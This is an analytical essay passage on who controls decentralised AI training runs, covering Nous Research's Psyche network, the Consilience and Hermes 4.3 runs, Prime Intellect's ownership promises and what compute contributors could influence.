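Psyche's documentation describes its aim as collaboration "between untrusted parties", so the network has to detect dishonest updates. Two honest clients rarely return exactly the same numbers for the same text, so a mismatch between their results does not show that one is dishonest. Rounding varies with the hardware, as it did in INTELLECT-2, and with the order of the additions. DisTrO adds variation because the clients' copies of the model differ slightly and each client picks the strongest waves from its own copy.

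A checker therefore has to decide how much difference to allow. Nous Research proposed using three measures together:

- The Jaccard index is the number of items two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either.
- The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the values.
- The Hamming distance counts the positions at which the two results differ.

If one client sends waves 3, 8, 15 and 20, and the client repeating its work sends 3, 8, 15 and 27, they share three of the five distinct waves, so the Jaccard index is 0.6. Real lists are far longer. A score of 0.6 could result from rounding or tampering, and to tell which, Nous Research had to find out by experiment how much honest clients usually differ. An attacker could also fool a single measure such as the Jaccard index, which stays the same if the right waves are sent in the wrong order.

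At launch, the company had only a theoretical model of verification, and it wanted experiments on how far an attacker could steer a run by slightly changing otherwise correct updates. *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, by LambdaClass, a software firm that helped develop Psyche, also says only that selected nodes "should" recompute other nodes' work and that the similarity measures are still "being explored". By comparison, INTELLECT-2's TOPLOC gave honest work and work from a swapped model widely separated scores.

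Without reliable checks, Nous Research had to control who joined. It ran Consilience on a testnet, a trial version of the network. In its first announcement of Psyche, the company said it would whitelist the computing power on the testnet and screen suppliers in a "centralized (trusted) environment". People who wanted to take part had to write to the company. It also said that testnet nodes could join any run, which presumably applied only to whitelisted machines. Nous Research planned to open the network to everyone over time.

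The entry requirements were also high. In a thread on the company's forum, *Doing a new 5090 build what are the odds*, someone building a computer with one high-end gaming card asked about contributing. A reply, apparently from the team, said that the testnet was taking groups with 64 H100s for the time being, in eight servers of eight GPUs each, and that smaller contributions would come later. Galaxy Research puts the price of such GPUs at upwards of $30,000 each, so 64 would cost about $1.9 million. The owners of idle gaming PCs, whom LambdaClass described as potential contributors, could not join this run.

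INTELLECT-2 admitted almost anyone and checked their work strictly, while Consilience admitted only approved suppliers because it could not yet check their work. Neither method gave suppliers a say over the training data. Screening also means that the company designing the run could turn away suppliers likely to object to its plans, which is a drawback for a project that hopes to share control. There is no sign that Nous Research turned anyone away for this reason.

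Galaxy Research distinguishes decentralised training, which anyone can join without permission, from distributed training, in which participants are admitted through something like a whitelist. By that definition Consilience was a distributed run, although Galaxy describes it as training on a decentralised network.

### Who wrote the configuration

According to Galaxy Research, the coordinator contract defines the model's architecture, the dataset and the number of clients required at the start of each epoch. Whoever configured the run must have chosen these values. For Consilience, that was almost certainly Nous Research, which writes in its launch announcement that "we combined" the datasets, "we chose" them over others and "we've opted" for a particular design.

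The powers over the run were divided roughly as follows:

| Power | Who held it in the Consilience run |
|---|---|
| Choosing the architecture, the text and the settings | Nous Research |
| Admitting machines | Nous Research, through the whitelist |
| Assigning text and picking witnesses | the contract, at random |
| Removing a machine that has stopped responding | the contract, after enough reports from other clients |
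| Pausing when too few clients or witnesses remain | the contract, automatically |
| Going back to an earlier checkpoint or changing the optimiser | Nous Research |
| Holding the account with the checkpoints | the Psyche Foundation, whose listed members include Nous Research's officers |
| Replacing the contract's code | whoever holds its upgrade authority, probably Nous Research |

The coordinator contract's powers were procedural. It could keep the run going without a human manager, and it applied the same rules to every client. Nous Research held all the powers that could affect what the model learned.

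Psyche can coordinate several runs at once, and each can be open to anyone or restricted to what Nous Research calls "a subset of trusted actors". Spheron, a company that sells access to GPUs, tells prospective contributors that they need a Solana wallet and must meet "the run's authorization requirements". On the testnet, Nous Research appears to have chosen the runs itself. The software is public, so another group with enough GPUs could set up its own network and make different choices.

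**Changing a run.** The clearest evidence of who was in charge is how the team responded when Consilience's loss, the measure of its prediction errors, suddenly jumped several times during training. Galaxy Research reports that the team went back to the last healthy checkpoint and added a safeguard to the optimiser. The safeguard came from OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and skips any update for which the loss or the gradient's size is several standard deviations from its average. For example, if recent losses averaged 2.00 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the limit was six standard deviations, the optimiser would skip an update with a loss of 2.07.

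This was a sensible way to repair a loss spike, but it shows that people at Nous Research could discard training that the network had already done and change how the rest of the run would proceed. They could do the same because they disliked what the model had learned. Galaxy's account doesn't mention any approval by the clients.

Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says that the contracts coordinate the company's later runs "with no human intermediary". This fairly describes routine work, such as assigning text and counting witnesses, but the Consilience repair shows that humans could still step in when the routine failed.

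**Choosing the data source.** If the data provider is a copy of the text on each client, a client's owner could alter that copy, and probably only the unfinished verification system would catch the change. If it is a server, whoever runs the server controls what the clients receive. Nous Research's first announcement advertises that participants can keep data private by running their own data server, which would suit a hospital with confidential records, for example. A Psyche run can therefore have public rules and secret training data. Consilience's sources, however, were all public, and Nous Research named them.

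Some clients uploaded the model after each epoch, and the checkpoints ended up in the Hugging Face account of the Psyche Foundation, which describes itself as a non-profit. Two of the account's four listed members, Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle, were Nous Research's chief scientist and chief technology officer when the company announced Psyche. A third is a Nous co-founder who goes by Teknium online, and the fourth is HJC Puro. The foundation is formally separate from Nous, but nothing on its account indicates independent oversight.

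The account also holds a set of initial weights for the 40-billion-parameter model, last updated on 30 April 2025. Consilience thus started from the project's own untrained weights, whereas INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 started from other companies' finished or half-finished models. Three other repositories hold trained versions, last updated on 15 May, 1 August and 14 August. These may come from separate attempts or from restarts like the one Galaxy describes.

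The most recent of the three shows about 170,000 downloads but only 25 likes. Many of the downloads probably came from training machines fetching the model at the start of an epoch. Whoever controls the account could delete or replace the files, though clients can also get the weights from each other, and anyone who has downloaded a checkpoint keeps their copy.

**Upgrading the contract.** A program on Solana can have an upgrade authority, an account that can replace the program's code. Its holder can permanently give up that power, after which nobody can change the program. Neither of Nous Research's two launch announcements names the holder for Psyche. The company described the core functions as still in development, and developers normally keep the authority at that stage so they can fix faults. If Nous Research kept it, the company could change the contract's rules whenever it chose.

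Psyche can also run without Solana, according to Galaxy Research. An ordinary server would then presumably do the contract's work. Solana adds a public record and rules that a server's owner could not change unnoticed.

### What Consilience was trained on

Consilience's text came from three public datasets. The last column shows each dataset's share of their combined 19 trillion tokens.

| Dataset | Contents | Tokens | Share |
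|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | English web pages | 14 trillion | 74% |
| FineWeb-2 | web pages in other languages, "with some less common languages removed" | 4 trillion | 21% |
| The Stack V2 | program code | about 0.2 trillion, repeated to make 1 trillion | 5% |

The listed datasets add up to one trillion tokens less than the planned 20 trillion, a gap as large as the total number of tokens used to train INTELLECT-1. The most likely explanation is rounding or a different count for FineWeb. Its makers put it at 15 trillion tokens, which would bring the total to exactly 20 trillion.

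Training would have used most web pages once and each piece of code about five times. Without the repetition, code would have made up about 1% of the text. Even with it, code's share was far below the 18% in INTELLECT-1.

Nous Research adopted multi-head latent attention (MLA) from DeepSeek's V3 model. Attention lets a language model use information from earlier tokens, and MLA stores that information in compressed form. The company preferred MLA to the method used in Llama because MLA can represent everything that method can, and more. Nous did not adopt DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, so Consilience uses all of its weights for every token.

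Nous Research chose Consilience's size partly according to who could use the model. It wanted the model to be small enough to train further on one server with eight data-centre GPUs and to run on an RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The model's 40 billion weights take up 80 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the gaming card could only hold a heavily compressed version. At half a byte each, the weights would take up 20 gigabytes.

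### A model of humanity's creative output

Nous Research wanted Consilience to be a true base model, "representative of the entirety of the creative output of humanity", and chose not to use specialised datasets meant to raise benchmark scores. This aim is the most explicit statement of values in any of the runs so far, because it describes what the model should reflect as well as what it should be able to do.

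There is a good argument for using the whole of FineWeb, which keeps more of the ways people write than the educational subset that made up most of INTELLECT-1's text. It also keeps more of the extremist forums, and models trained on it are somewhat less accurate in exams. FineWeb is itself filtered, and its makers chose many of the filters by training small models and comparing their benchmark scores, so Consilience inherited some of the tuning that Nous Research wanted to avoid.

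It is less clear that the mix represents humanity. If every web page counts equally, the people who publish most online have the most influence, which favours English. If every person counted equally, English would get much less than 74%, since most people don't speak it. If creative works were the unit, novels and plays would matter more than product pages. Nous Research took web pages roughly in proportion to their volume, then repeated the code five times and removed some languages, so it did not strictly follow any of these rules.

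The removal of languages fits the stated aim least well. FineWeb-2 covers more than a thousand languages, many of them with very little text online. The announcement does not name the languages Nous Research removed, give a cut-off or explain the decision. The reason may have been practical. Automatic tools often misidentify rare languages, so a collection labelled as one of them can consist largely of spam or text in another language. A few million tokens would also have taught the model little. Still, speakers of those languages are part of humanity, and one more sentence could have told them whether theirs was included.

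A vote among GPU suppliers would not necessarily have protected speakers of rare languages. Groups that own 64 H100s are unlikely to include many of these speakers, and they might have preferred more code in the training data. Giving contributors a say would widen control from one company to a few organisations with expensive hardware, which would still be far from representing humanity as Consilience was meant to.

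The announcement also did not propose a way to measure success. It is much harder to show that a model does not represent humanity's creative output than to show that it missed a promised exam score, so contributors had little basis for holding Nous Research to this aim.

Because of its doubts about annealing, Nous Research planned to release the raw model first, then an annealed version for people who wanted something easier to use. Users would have had one real choice, which version to use, but the company would still have selected the annealing text and therefore how the annealed version differed from the raw one. The Psyche Foundation's account listed no version labelled as annealed when its last Consilience checkpoint was from August 2025.

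### Whether outsiders had a say

There is no public sign that Nous Research asked anyone outside the company about Consilience's data. It did once ask for feedback and suggestions about a different model, in *Psyche's Next Training Run*, a post on its forum dated 17 March 2025. The post proposed a second testnet run, which would fine-tune a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series on the data for Hermes 3, one of Nous Research's own assistants. It estimated that this would cost $3,000 to $5,000 on ordinary rented GPUs.

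The proposal already named the starting model and the fine-tuning data, which earlier evidence suggests are the two choices that matter most for a model's values. Readers could object or suggest something else, but nothing committed the company to follow them. Nous Research's *Psyche Network* forum section lists the post with 208 views and no replies. A thread about pooling contributions had six replies.

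The lack of replies is weak evidence that contributors didn't care. Few people knew about the forum, much of the project's discussion probably took place in chat, and people have little reason to write a careful answer to a request that comes with no promise.

The post also treats the first run as settled, describing it as a 20-billion-parameter model with MLA. By the launch in May, weeks later, Nous Research had doubled Consilience to 40 billion parameters, and the forum section has no thread about the change. The change was significant for anyone lending GPUs, since a model twice as large needs about twice as much computation to train on the same amount of text.

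As with INTELLECT-1, organisations that had published datasets or methods influenced the model more than those that supplied GPUs. Hugging Face built FineWeb and FineWeb-2, DeepSeek designed the attention method, and the Allen Institute supplied the safeguard against loss spikes.

### "Not controlled by any single entity"

A single company, Nous Research, chose Consilience's architecture, data, settings and planned releases, and selected the participants. Nous lists "creating models that aren't controlled by any single entity" among Psyche's alignment benefits, but that claim is wrong about who decided what Consilience would learn.

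Psyche's design largely prevents any single party from stopping a run or hiding its rules. If a cloud company withdraws its GPUs or a government closes one site, the other clients can carry on from the latest checkpoint. The contract's record is public, so a supplier can check which phase the run is in, who is taking part and whether the same rules apply to all. INTELLECT-2's contributors mostly had to trust Prime Intellect's server for this information. Psyche's design is valuable to people who mainly fear that an outsider will censor a model or that its developer will change the rules in secret.

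However, Nous Research could stop the Consilience run. It could remove suppliers from the whitelist until the run fell below its minimum number of clients, and it later ended the run to turn to other models. The promise that nobody can stop a run would hold only on an open network, with a contract that no one can replace and enough independent suppliers to keep the run going.

Even then, one party would have written the rules. A contract that nobody can change would stop the company from altering the data halfway through, but it would also stop the suppliers from changing the company's original choices. If they discovered in the third month that the data mix left out their language, nobody could add it. Making a run harder to interfere with can therefore conflict with giving its participants a say. A contract could do both if its rules included a procedure for changing the data mix, such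 as a vote between epochs, but none of Nous Research's announcements describes one.

The claim can also refer to the whole field instead of a single model. Nous Research hopes that many groups of researchers will test ideas in parallel and that Psyche will provide the computing power for the promising ones. No single company would then be the author of every model, though each model might still have only one author. This is the most realistic version of the claim, and it resembles Prime Intellect's later pitch to customers who want to own their models. It depends on whether people outside the company can afford to start runs and attract suppliers to them. In the summer of 2025, a supplier who disliked Consilience's data mix could copy the code and the latest checkpoint, but would still have needed to find other groups with dozens of H100s who wanted the same changes.

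## Psyche after Consilience: parallel runs and Hermes post-training

Nous Research planned to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens but moved on after about 1.2 trillion, or 6%. The 1.2 trillion figure comes from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), because Nous gave no count when it announced the change. The last checkpoint in the Psyche Foundation's account dates from 14 August 2025, three months after the launch. At that pace the full run would have taken more than four years.

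### Who ended Consilience

In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research wrote that the run had shown it could train a large model over the internet, and that it was now moving "from provability to performance". Psyche would train several smaller models in parallel instead of one large one. Nous had also rewritten the software so that the network could fine-tune existing models as well as pretrain new ones, and it planned to add reinforcement learning later.

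Nous made this decision itself. It mentioned no consultation with GPU suppliers and no rule in the coordinator contract that required one. Some suppliers may have known in advance or welcomed the change, but there is no public sign that Nous asked them. The contract can pause a run when too few machines remain, but Nous could abandon a run even while suppliers were still willing to provide machines.

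Consilience's test scores make the decision easy to understand. Lidin and colleagues tested the August checkpoint on seven multiple-choice benchmarks without worked examples in the prompt. It scored slightly below chance on MMLU, and INTELLECT-1, a quarter of its size, beat it on all seven. Nous later did better with far less computation, using a mixture-of-experts model that Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle (2026) describe in *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*. That model uses 1 billion of its 10 billion parameters for each token.

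| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Nous's mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 10 billion (1 billion per token) |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.05 trillion |
| MMLU | 32.7% | 24.2% | 37.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8% | 55.8% | 73.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8% | 31.1% | 46.3% |
| HellaSwag | 70.3% | 63.7% | 70.1% |

Consilience took about 45 times as much computation as the mixture-of-experts model, estimated roughly as the parameters used per token times the number of tokens. The comparison of scores is somewhat unfair, because the other two models finished with a phase of falling learning rate, which usually raises scores, and Consilience apparently never reached that phase. Also, about a quarter of its planned text was code or in languages other than English, which these tests barely cover. I don't expect those two handicaps to account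 for the whole gap, and the loss spikes and lightly filtered web text may also have lowered its scores.

Suppliers who still wanted a model of humanity's whole creative output could have continued training from the last checkpoint, but nobody appears to have done so.

### Six small models for comparing data

Nous called the next runs ablations. In an ablation, a team trains several models that differ in one respect and compares the results to settle the training recipe cheaply before a large run. Nous said it was mixing six public datasets: FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb2-HQ, FinePDFs, DCLM-Baseline, Stack-Edu and Nemotron-CC-Math.

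In autumn 2025 the Psyche Foundation listed six models with 4 billion parameters whose names begin with "dm", almost certainly for "data mix". It also listed a set of initial weights called consilience-dm-init. If all six models started from those weights, as the name suggests, differences between them would come mainly from the text. The names point to these comparisons:

| Name after "dm-" | Probable training text | What it could test |
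|---|---|---|
| fwedu-baseline | FineWeb-Edu | one web filter alone |
| dclm-baseline | DCLM | the rival web filter alone |
| fwedu-dclm | both | whether combining them helps |
| fwedu-dclm-fpdf | both, plus FinePDFs | the effect of text from PDF files |
| fwedu-dclm-stack | both, plus Stack-Edu | the effect of program code |
| fwedu-dclm-stack-nmath | both, plus code and Nemotron-CC-Math | the effect of adding mathematics to code |

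The names show what each mix contains but not the proportions. Nous does not appear to have published the scores, the measure it used or which mix won.

Nous probably favoured the pairing of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, at least for research. Hugging Face shows that someone updated the model trained on this pair again in January 2026, months after the first round. The foundation's account also gained initial weights for a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion parameters, the same size as the one Peng and colleagues trained on equal parts of the two datasets. However, a team might also choose an even split of two well-known datasets without comparing alternatives.

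The measure matters because it determines which text counts as good. Peng and colleagues tested their models on ARC, BoolQ, HellaSwag, MMLU, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Winogrande, which cover school science, general knowledge, reading and common sense, all in English. If Nous judged the data mixes by the same tests, adding more poetry or Swahili to a mix would not have raised its score. Wettig and colleagues found that MMLU and HellaSwag favour web pages on different subjects, so the choice of test can change the result even within such a set.

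None of the six names includes FineWeb2-HQ, the only announced dataset devoted to languages other than English. Nous may have tested it later.

For Consilience, Nous had avoided specialised datasets meant to raise benchmark scores, because it wanted the model to reflect everything people write. It reversed that principle in the comparisons, where most of the new datasets are selections of educational or high-quality material. The change is a reasonable response to a model that scored below chance on MMLU, but it replaced the aim Nous had advertised to suppliers, and Nous again made the decision alone.

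Peng and colleagues trained their larger models on 64 NVIDIA B200 GPUs with standard data-centre software, apparently without Psyche. Their method saves computation by training the model on averages of several neighbouring tokens, instead of single tokens, for part of the run. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss in 4,768 GPU-hours this way than ordinary training reached in 12,311. Using about 60% fewer GPU-hours reduces a company's need for other people's GPUs.

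### Hermes 4.3, trained twice

Nous had also promised to use Psyche to build a version of its assistant Hermes 4 on Seed-OSS-36B, a base model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Nous liked that the model was small enough to run on a single GPU or a MacBook, and thought it was better than Llama at reasoning and using tools. The resulting model, Hermes 4.3, was the first production model that Nous post-trained entirely on Psyche, according to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*.

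This run used 24 nodes in data centres, which together processed 144,000 tokens per second. Nous did not name the nodes' owners. They may have belonged to independent suppliers, or Nous may have rented some or all of them.

*Hermes 4.3 36B*, Hugging Face's copy of the model card, lists about 5 million training examples totaling 60 billion tokens. At the reported speed, one pass over that much text takes just under five days. Nous generated a new collection of examples for the Hermes 4 series, emphasizing reasoning that had passed a check, and followed the same recipe as for the earlier Hermes 4 models.

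Nous trained the model twice. It first used an ordinary cluster and the standard optimiser, AdamW, then repeated the training on Psyche with DisTrO. The Psyche version scored higher on all 12 published tests, by an average of 2.2 points. These are half of them:

| Test | Psyche | Ordinary cluster |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 | 73.9 |
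| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 80.7 | 79.7 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 69.7 | 64.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 6.0 | 5.6 |

There was only one run of each kind, so the lead could come from the optimiser or from chance. The result is still good evidence that training over the internet doesn't have to make a model worse. Nous also reported that communication between the nodes added almost no time.

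Nous already had a finished Hermes 4.3 from the first run when the Psyche nodes started the second. A supplier who objected to the training data could therefore have refused to take part, but this would not have prevented the model from being made.

Nous released the Psyche version as the main model and the other version as a research artefact. It also released the test answers and their scores. A user's copy of the model on Ollama, *Hermes 4.3 36B*, carries the Apache 2.0 licence.

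### A model that seldom refuses

Hermes 4.3 had an explicit value objective, which was to do what its user wants and rarely refuse. Nous Research describes the model as "aligned to you", and had presented the Hermes 4 series on its forum as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned". Nous wrote that aim into the training recipe, which the 24 nodes ran.

To measure success, Nous built RefusalBench, a set of requests that other companies' models commonly turn down. Hermes 4.3 answered 74.6% of them, compared with 59.5% for the best earlier Hermes 4 model, 51.3% for xAI's Grok 4 and 11.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5. A higher score is better by Nous's definition, but a company that trains its models to decline such requests would presumably count many of these answers as failures.

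"Neutral" is therefore a generous description. A model that obeys every user treats its users alike, but it puts their wishes ahead of the interests of anyone a request might harm. Nous chose that ranking, and there is a case for it, since a model that refuses too much is paternalistic and useless for some legitimate work, and people disagree about where to draw the line.

The company's latest value objective is quite different. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (November 2026) presents a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B that Nous post-trained "to reinforce Western values". Nous had found that Qwen refused or deflected politically sensitive questions, or answered them in the Chinese government's terms.

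It wrote 803 test prompts on seven subjects, among them freedom of expression, democracy, surveillance and the free market. Each prompt came with two to four facts from a source article, and another model, Grok 4.7, judged the answers in two ways:

- **Facts.** An answer that states every required fact scores 5, and one that misses a single fact scores 4. An answer that contradicts any fact scores 0, however many others it gets right.
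- **Propaganda.** The judge looks for places where the answer adopts the Chinese state's account as its own, and must quote the phrase. Reporting the official line as the official line does not count.

With step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen averaged 2.32 on facts and adopted the official account in 22% of its answers. Arete averaged 2.98 and adopted the official account in 0.9%, close to the rates for models from American and European companies, such as Gemma 4 31B (0.5%) and Mistral Large 4 (0.3%).

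This is a large change, and requiring the judge to quote a phrase makes its verdicts easy to check. But the propaganda score measures distance from one government's positions, which is only part of what "Western values" could mean. An answer that repeated the American government's positions would lose no points on the propaganda score, though it might lose some on facts. Western countries also disagree about several of the seven subjects, including how far the state should intervene in markets.

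Nous argues that the leading laboratories have similar worldviews, so their models could all fail in the same way. It also argues that more developers should build models around their own values. This would produce a wider choice of models. Nous published Arete's weights, test and training data, so a group with other values could reuse much of the work. Nous set Arete's objective itself, as it had for Consilience and Hermes, whichever machines it used for Arete.

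### Psyche in late 2026

Psyche still exists, but Nous has put other products first. In August 2026, the company's website listed it after Hermes Agent, the Hermes models and the portal for paying customers. Hermes 4.3 is the only model marked as post-trained on Psyche in the company's list of releases (Nous Research, *Hermes Agent*). The newer entries are a mathematics model, a programming model and Hermes Agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's server. In October, investors led by Robot Ventures valued the company at $1.5 billion, according to Bipsiq's *Nous Research Raises $90 Million Series B at $1.5 Billion Valuation* (2026).

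The January 2026 update to the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM model is the latest dated trace of a Psyche training run, though it may have been only a change to the model's files. There is no public sign that anyone other than Nous has created a run, although the published code makes this possible.

No proposal on the Nous forum changed a run. As of May 2026, the latest post about Psyche in Nous Research's *Updates & Announcements* was "Psyche - Future Directions", from 9 October 2025, which had 107 views and no replies. In February 2026 the company opened forum sections for training runs and for compute contributions. Its post introducing the compute section had nine views and no replies.

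Outsiders probably still need Nous Research's approval to join. Nous advertised Psyche as infrastructure that "allows anyone to participate in training", but it does not appear to have announced the promised move to open entry. Lidin and colleagues still classed Consilience as whitelisted in March 2026.

Covenant AI showed that open entry is possible at this scale by pretraining Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens over Bittensor, the blockchain network that had hosted the much smaller permissionless run of 2025. Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs could take part, though that hardware is expensive. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the run overtook Consilience as the largest of its kind.

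To deal with dishonest updates, Covenant AI had a validator apply a participant's update to the model and measure how much the loss fell, both on the text assigned to that participant and on other text. If the loss fell more on the other text, the participant had probably not trained on its own share and received a negative score. The validator then chose which updates to include in each round, and the software scaled them so that none could dominate the average.

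This check is more flexible than INTELLECT-2's because it accepts any calculation that improves the model. But Covenant AI chose the text used to measure improvement, which was web pages from DCLM, followed by a short final phase of instructions, code, mathematics and other selected material. A participant who trained on something else in the hope of a better model would lose influence. Participants did affect the schedule. When fewer joined than expected, the team held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps so the run could still reach its planned number of tokens.

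## What compute contributors hold: credit, ownership claims, departure and copying

Compute contributors had no vote in any INTELLECT or Psyche run. They received public credit, and Prime Intellect made an early promise of part-ownership. They could leave a run whenever they liked and could copy and retrain a model once its weights were public. Copying gives them the most influence over a model's values, but anyone can do it, including people who contributed no compute.

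### Prime Intellect's promise of shared ownership

In its introductory post in April 2024, Prime Intellect (2024) wrote that anyone would be able to contribute compute, capital and code to open models and "share in their ownership and benefits". It invited readers to sign up and "earn ownership in groundbreaking models". In a press release, Prime Intellect (2024) also listed data and expertise as contributions.

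Shared ownership was the last of four planned steps. The company would first pool GPUs from many suppliers, then write software for distributed training, then train open models with outside help. Finally, it would launch a protocol, a set of programs on a blockchain, to reward contributors and let them govern the models together. CoinFund, an investment firm that co-led the first funding round, said the idea was to let developers "tokenize" their models, or divide ownership into units that people can hold and trade.

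The post gave contributors no rights. It did not say how much ownership a GPU-hour would earn, and it mentioned exploring forms of decentralised governance without describing any. It ended with a disclaimer that it was not an offer to sell securities.

Six months later, Prime Intellect asked for GPUs to train INTELLECT-1 without offering ownership or payment. After finishing the model, it listed "new economic incentives" among its future plans. In the technical report, Jaghouar and colleagues note that Bitcoin's network grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years, and argue that the right incentives could give community training more computing power than any central facility. That is a good argument for paying suppliers, but it doesn't depend on giving them a say in decisions.

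The promise gradually disappeared from the company's public statements. In March 2025, ChainCatcher's *Decentralized AI protocol Prime Intellect completes $15 million financing* (2025) still described the company as building a peer-to-peer protocol. Two months later, blocmates' *What Is Prime Intellect?* (2025), an article for cryptocurrency readers, called the protocol the final piece of the plan. Prime Intellect's own funding post, *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025), now mentions neither the protocol nor contributor ownership, so the company may have reworded the post.

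By July 2026, Prime Intellect was offering model ownership to customers. Its *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* invites companies to train "frontier models you own" on their own data. A profile of Prime Intellect by the research firm Sacra lists GPU rental, managed training and other computing services as the company's sources of revenue, and mentions tokenised ownership only as a way the business might expand.

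### What the ledger recorded

Prime Intellect built one part of the plan, the blockchain ledger used in INTELLECT-2. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that the ledger stored each run's details, its owner and the work each contributor's machines did. Contributors and the run's owner each had a cryptographic address, which they used to sign transactions and prove who they were.

"Ownership" on this ledger meant being in charge of the run, so the owner of INTELLECT-2 was presumably Prime Intellect. A contributor's entry recorded their work, like a timesheet. It could be used to calculate wages or shares, but only if someone agreed to pay them.

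Contributors to the later SYNTHETIC-2 project appeared on a public map and leaderboard. Prime Intellect also mentioned a reward that would be lost if a machine did faulty work, but did not say what the reward was worth.

There is no public evidence that Prime Intellect ever gave contributors a share in a model, a live token or a voting right. defi-kai, a commentator on cryptocurrency projects, wrote after INTELLECT-2 that the network's token was meant to represent both governance and a claim on model ownership. The protocol was then a trial version that had yet to introduce live tokens or pay contributors. INTELLECT-2's contributors made their deposits in test tokens that the company supplied. Prime Intellect archived the protocol's code in January 2026, which makes a later launch in that form unlikely.

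The terms for Psyche are harder to establish. In May 2025, a thread on its forum, *Mining Pool Contributions*, discussed a "mining pool", a cryptocurrency term for many people combining their resources and dividing the earnings. One user, arcenio (2025), answered a question with "I think so" and pointed to a team member's message. It is unclear what pool members would receive, and there is no public sign that the pool gave them a say over Consilience. A pool could even reduce a small supplier's influence, because its manager might decide which runs to support.

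### A share of income and a right to decide

Even if Prime Intellect had kept its promise, part-ownership could have meant either a share of the earnings or a right to make decisions. Suppose the company had earned $1 million from INTELLECT-1 and set aside $100,000 for suppliers, divided by GPU-hours. A supplier of a tenth of the hours would have received $10,000 but no power to add to the training data. Suppliers could also have had a right to decide without receiving any money, as members of many clubs do.

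A token can combine a claim on income with voting rights, but the two may conflict. Holders who mainly want income have a reason to support whatever data and model behaviour will sell. If the tokens are tradable, people can also buy votes without supplying a GPU.

A claim on income is also hard to combine with an open release. The Apache licence lets anyone use INTELLECT-1 commercially without paying, so there are no compulsory fees to divide. Prime Intellect suggested in its introductory post that "programmable licenses" could fund models, presumably through terms that would collect payments automatically. Such a licence could have provided income for contributors, but it would also have made the model harder to copy and change. Contributors who cared mainly about the model's values were probably better off with the free licence.

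### When leaving gives contributors leverage

INTELLECT-1's software made it easy for a single node to leave. Every node sent a signal every two seconds, and the system removed any node that sent no signal for six seconds. A node leaving on purpose could send a notice and drop out immediately. If a node failed while the others were averaging their changes to the model, the remaining nodes tried again without it.

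Losing several nodes at once was more serious. At one point 4 of 12 nodes dropped out together, and Jaghouar and colleagues report that such a loss can make training unstable. The average then covered 8 copies of the model instead of 12, which probably made the updates noisier. The team resumed from a saved checkpoint and lost any training done after that checkpoint.

This is the best evidence from these runs that contributors acting together could have disrupted training, though it was apparently a technical failure and not a protest. It also shows that the damage would have been limited, because a coordinator can return to the last checkpoint and continue with the remaining machines. With 8 nodes instead of 12, the rest of the run would take about one and a half times as long.

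The coordinator could also rent replacement GPUs, so the rental price roughly limits what it would concede to keep the original suppliers. Rental prices vary, but at an assumed $2 to $3 an hour per H100, four nodes with 32 GPUs would cost about $1,500 to $2,300 a day. Replacing all 112 GPUs that INTELLECT-1 used at its peak, for the full 42 days, would have cost $226,000 to $339,000. Prime Intellect had raised $5.5 million that spring and ran a marketplace for renting GPUs.

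INTELLECT-1 was meant to show that a community could train a large model. If its contributors had walked out over the data mix, Prime Intellect could have finished the model on rented machines, but the demonstration would have failed. A public walkout might therefore have achieved more than would be expected from the price of renting replacements, provided the contributors could agree on a demand.

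INTELLECT-2's contributors had less leverage. Jaghouar and colleagues designed the run so that a machine with four gaming cards could take part, which made suppliers easy to replace. When one machine left, the others produced more of the answers and training continued. The whole model cost about $100,000, according to TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model trained across the globe* (2025), so even losing every contributor would have been affordable.

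The system also did little to help contributors find one another. Jaghouar and colleagues let only the orchestrator see the machines' internet addresses and rejected a design in which machines would exchange weights directly. Both decisions protected contributors from attack, but anyone organising a walkout would have had to find the others through the public chat. Meanwhile, the company could quickly block any machine it judged to be misbehaving.

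More contributors would not necessarily mean more leverage. When Prime Intellect attracted over 1,250 GPUs to SYNTHETIC-2 in three days, each GPU was less than a thousandth of the total. Some contributors had rented their GPUs from the company to donate them, so they were in effect donating money, and the company already had access to the machines.

Suppliers have the most leverage when a few of them own most of the machines, can act together and are hard to replace. Consilience came closest to this, because Nous Research was taking groups with 64 H100s and the run would pause if too few clients remained. It was also a much larger project, and at INTELLECT-1's efficiency its planned 20 trillion tokens would have needed about 3.5 million H100-hours, or $7 million to $11 million at the same rental prices. Anyone supplying a large share of that computing power would have been expensive to replace.

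But compute contributors also had little reason to stay and bargain. In its first announcement of Psyche, Nous Research presented the freedom to leave for better opportunities as an advantage of joining. A supplier that can easily find another use for its GPUs can credibly threaten to leave, but will often prefer to leave without bargaining. Nous would then not know whether the supplier left because of the training data or because another customer paid more.

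In practice, it was the coordinators who withdrew. Nous stopped training Consilience at about 6% of its planned length, and Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 without outside compute suppliers.

### Choosing among runs

A supplier who dislikes one run's plan could join another. This can affect models' values only if several coordinators are recruiting at the same time, with different aims and with requirements the supplier can meet. They must also publish the data, objective and release terms in advance, since otherwise suppliers can only choose by reputation.

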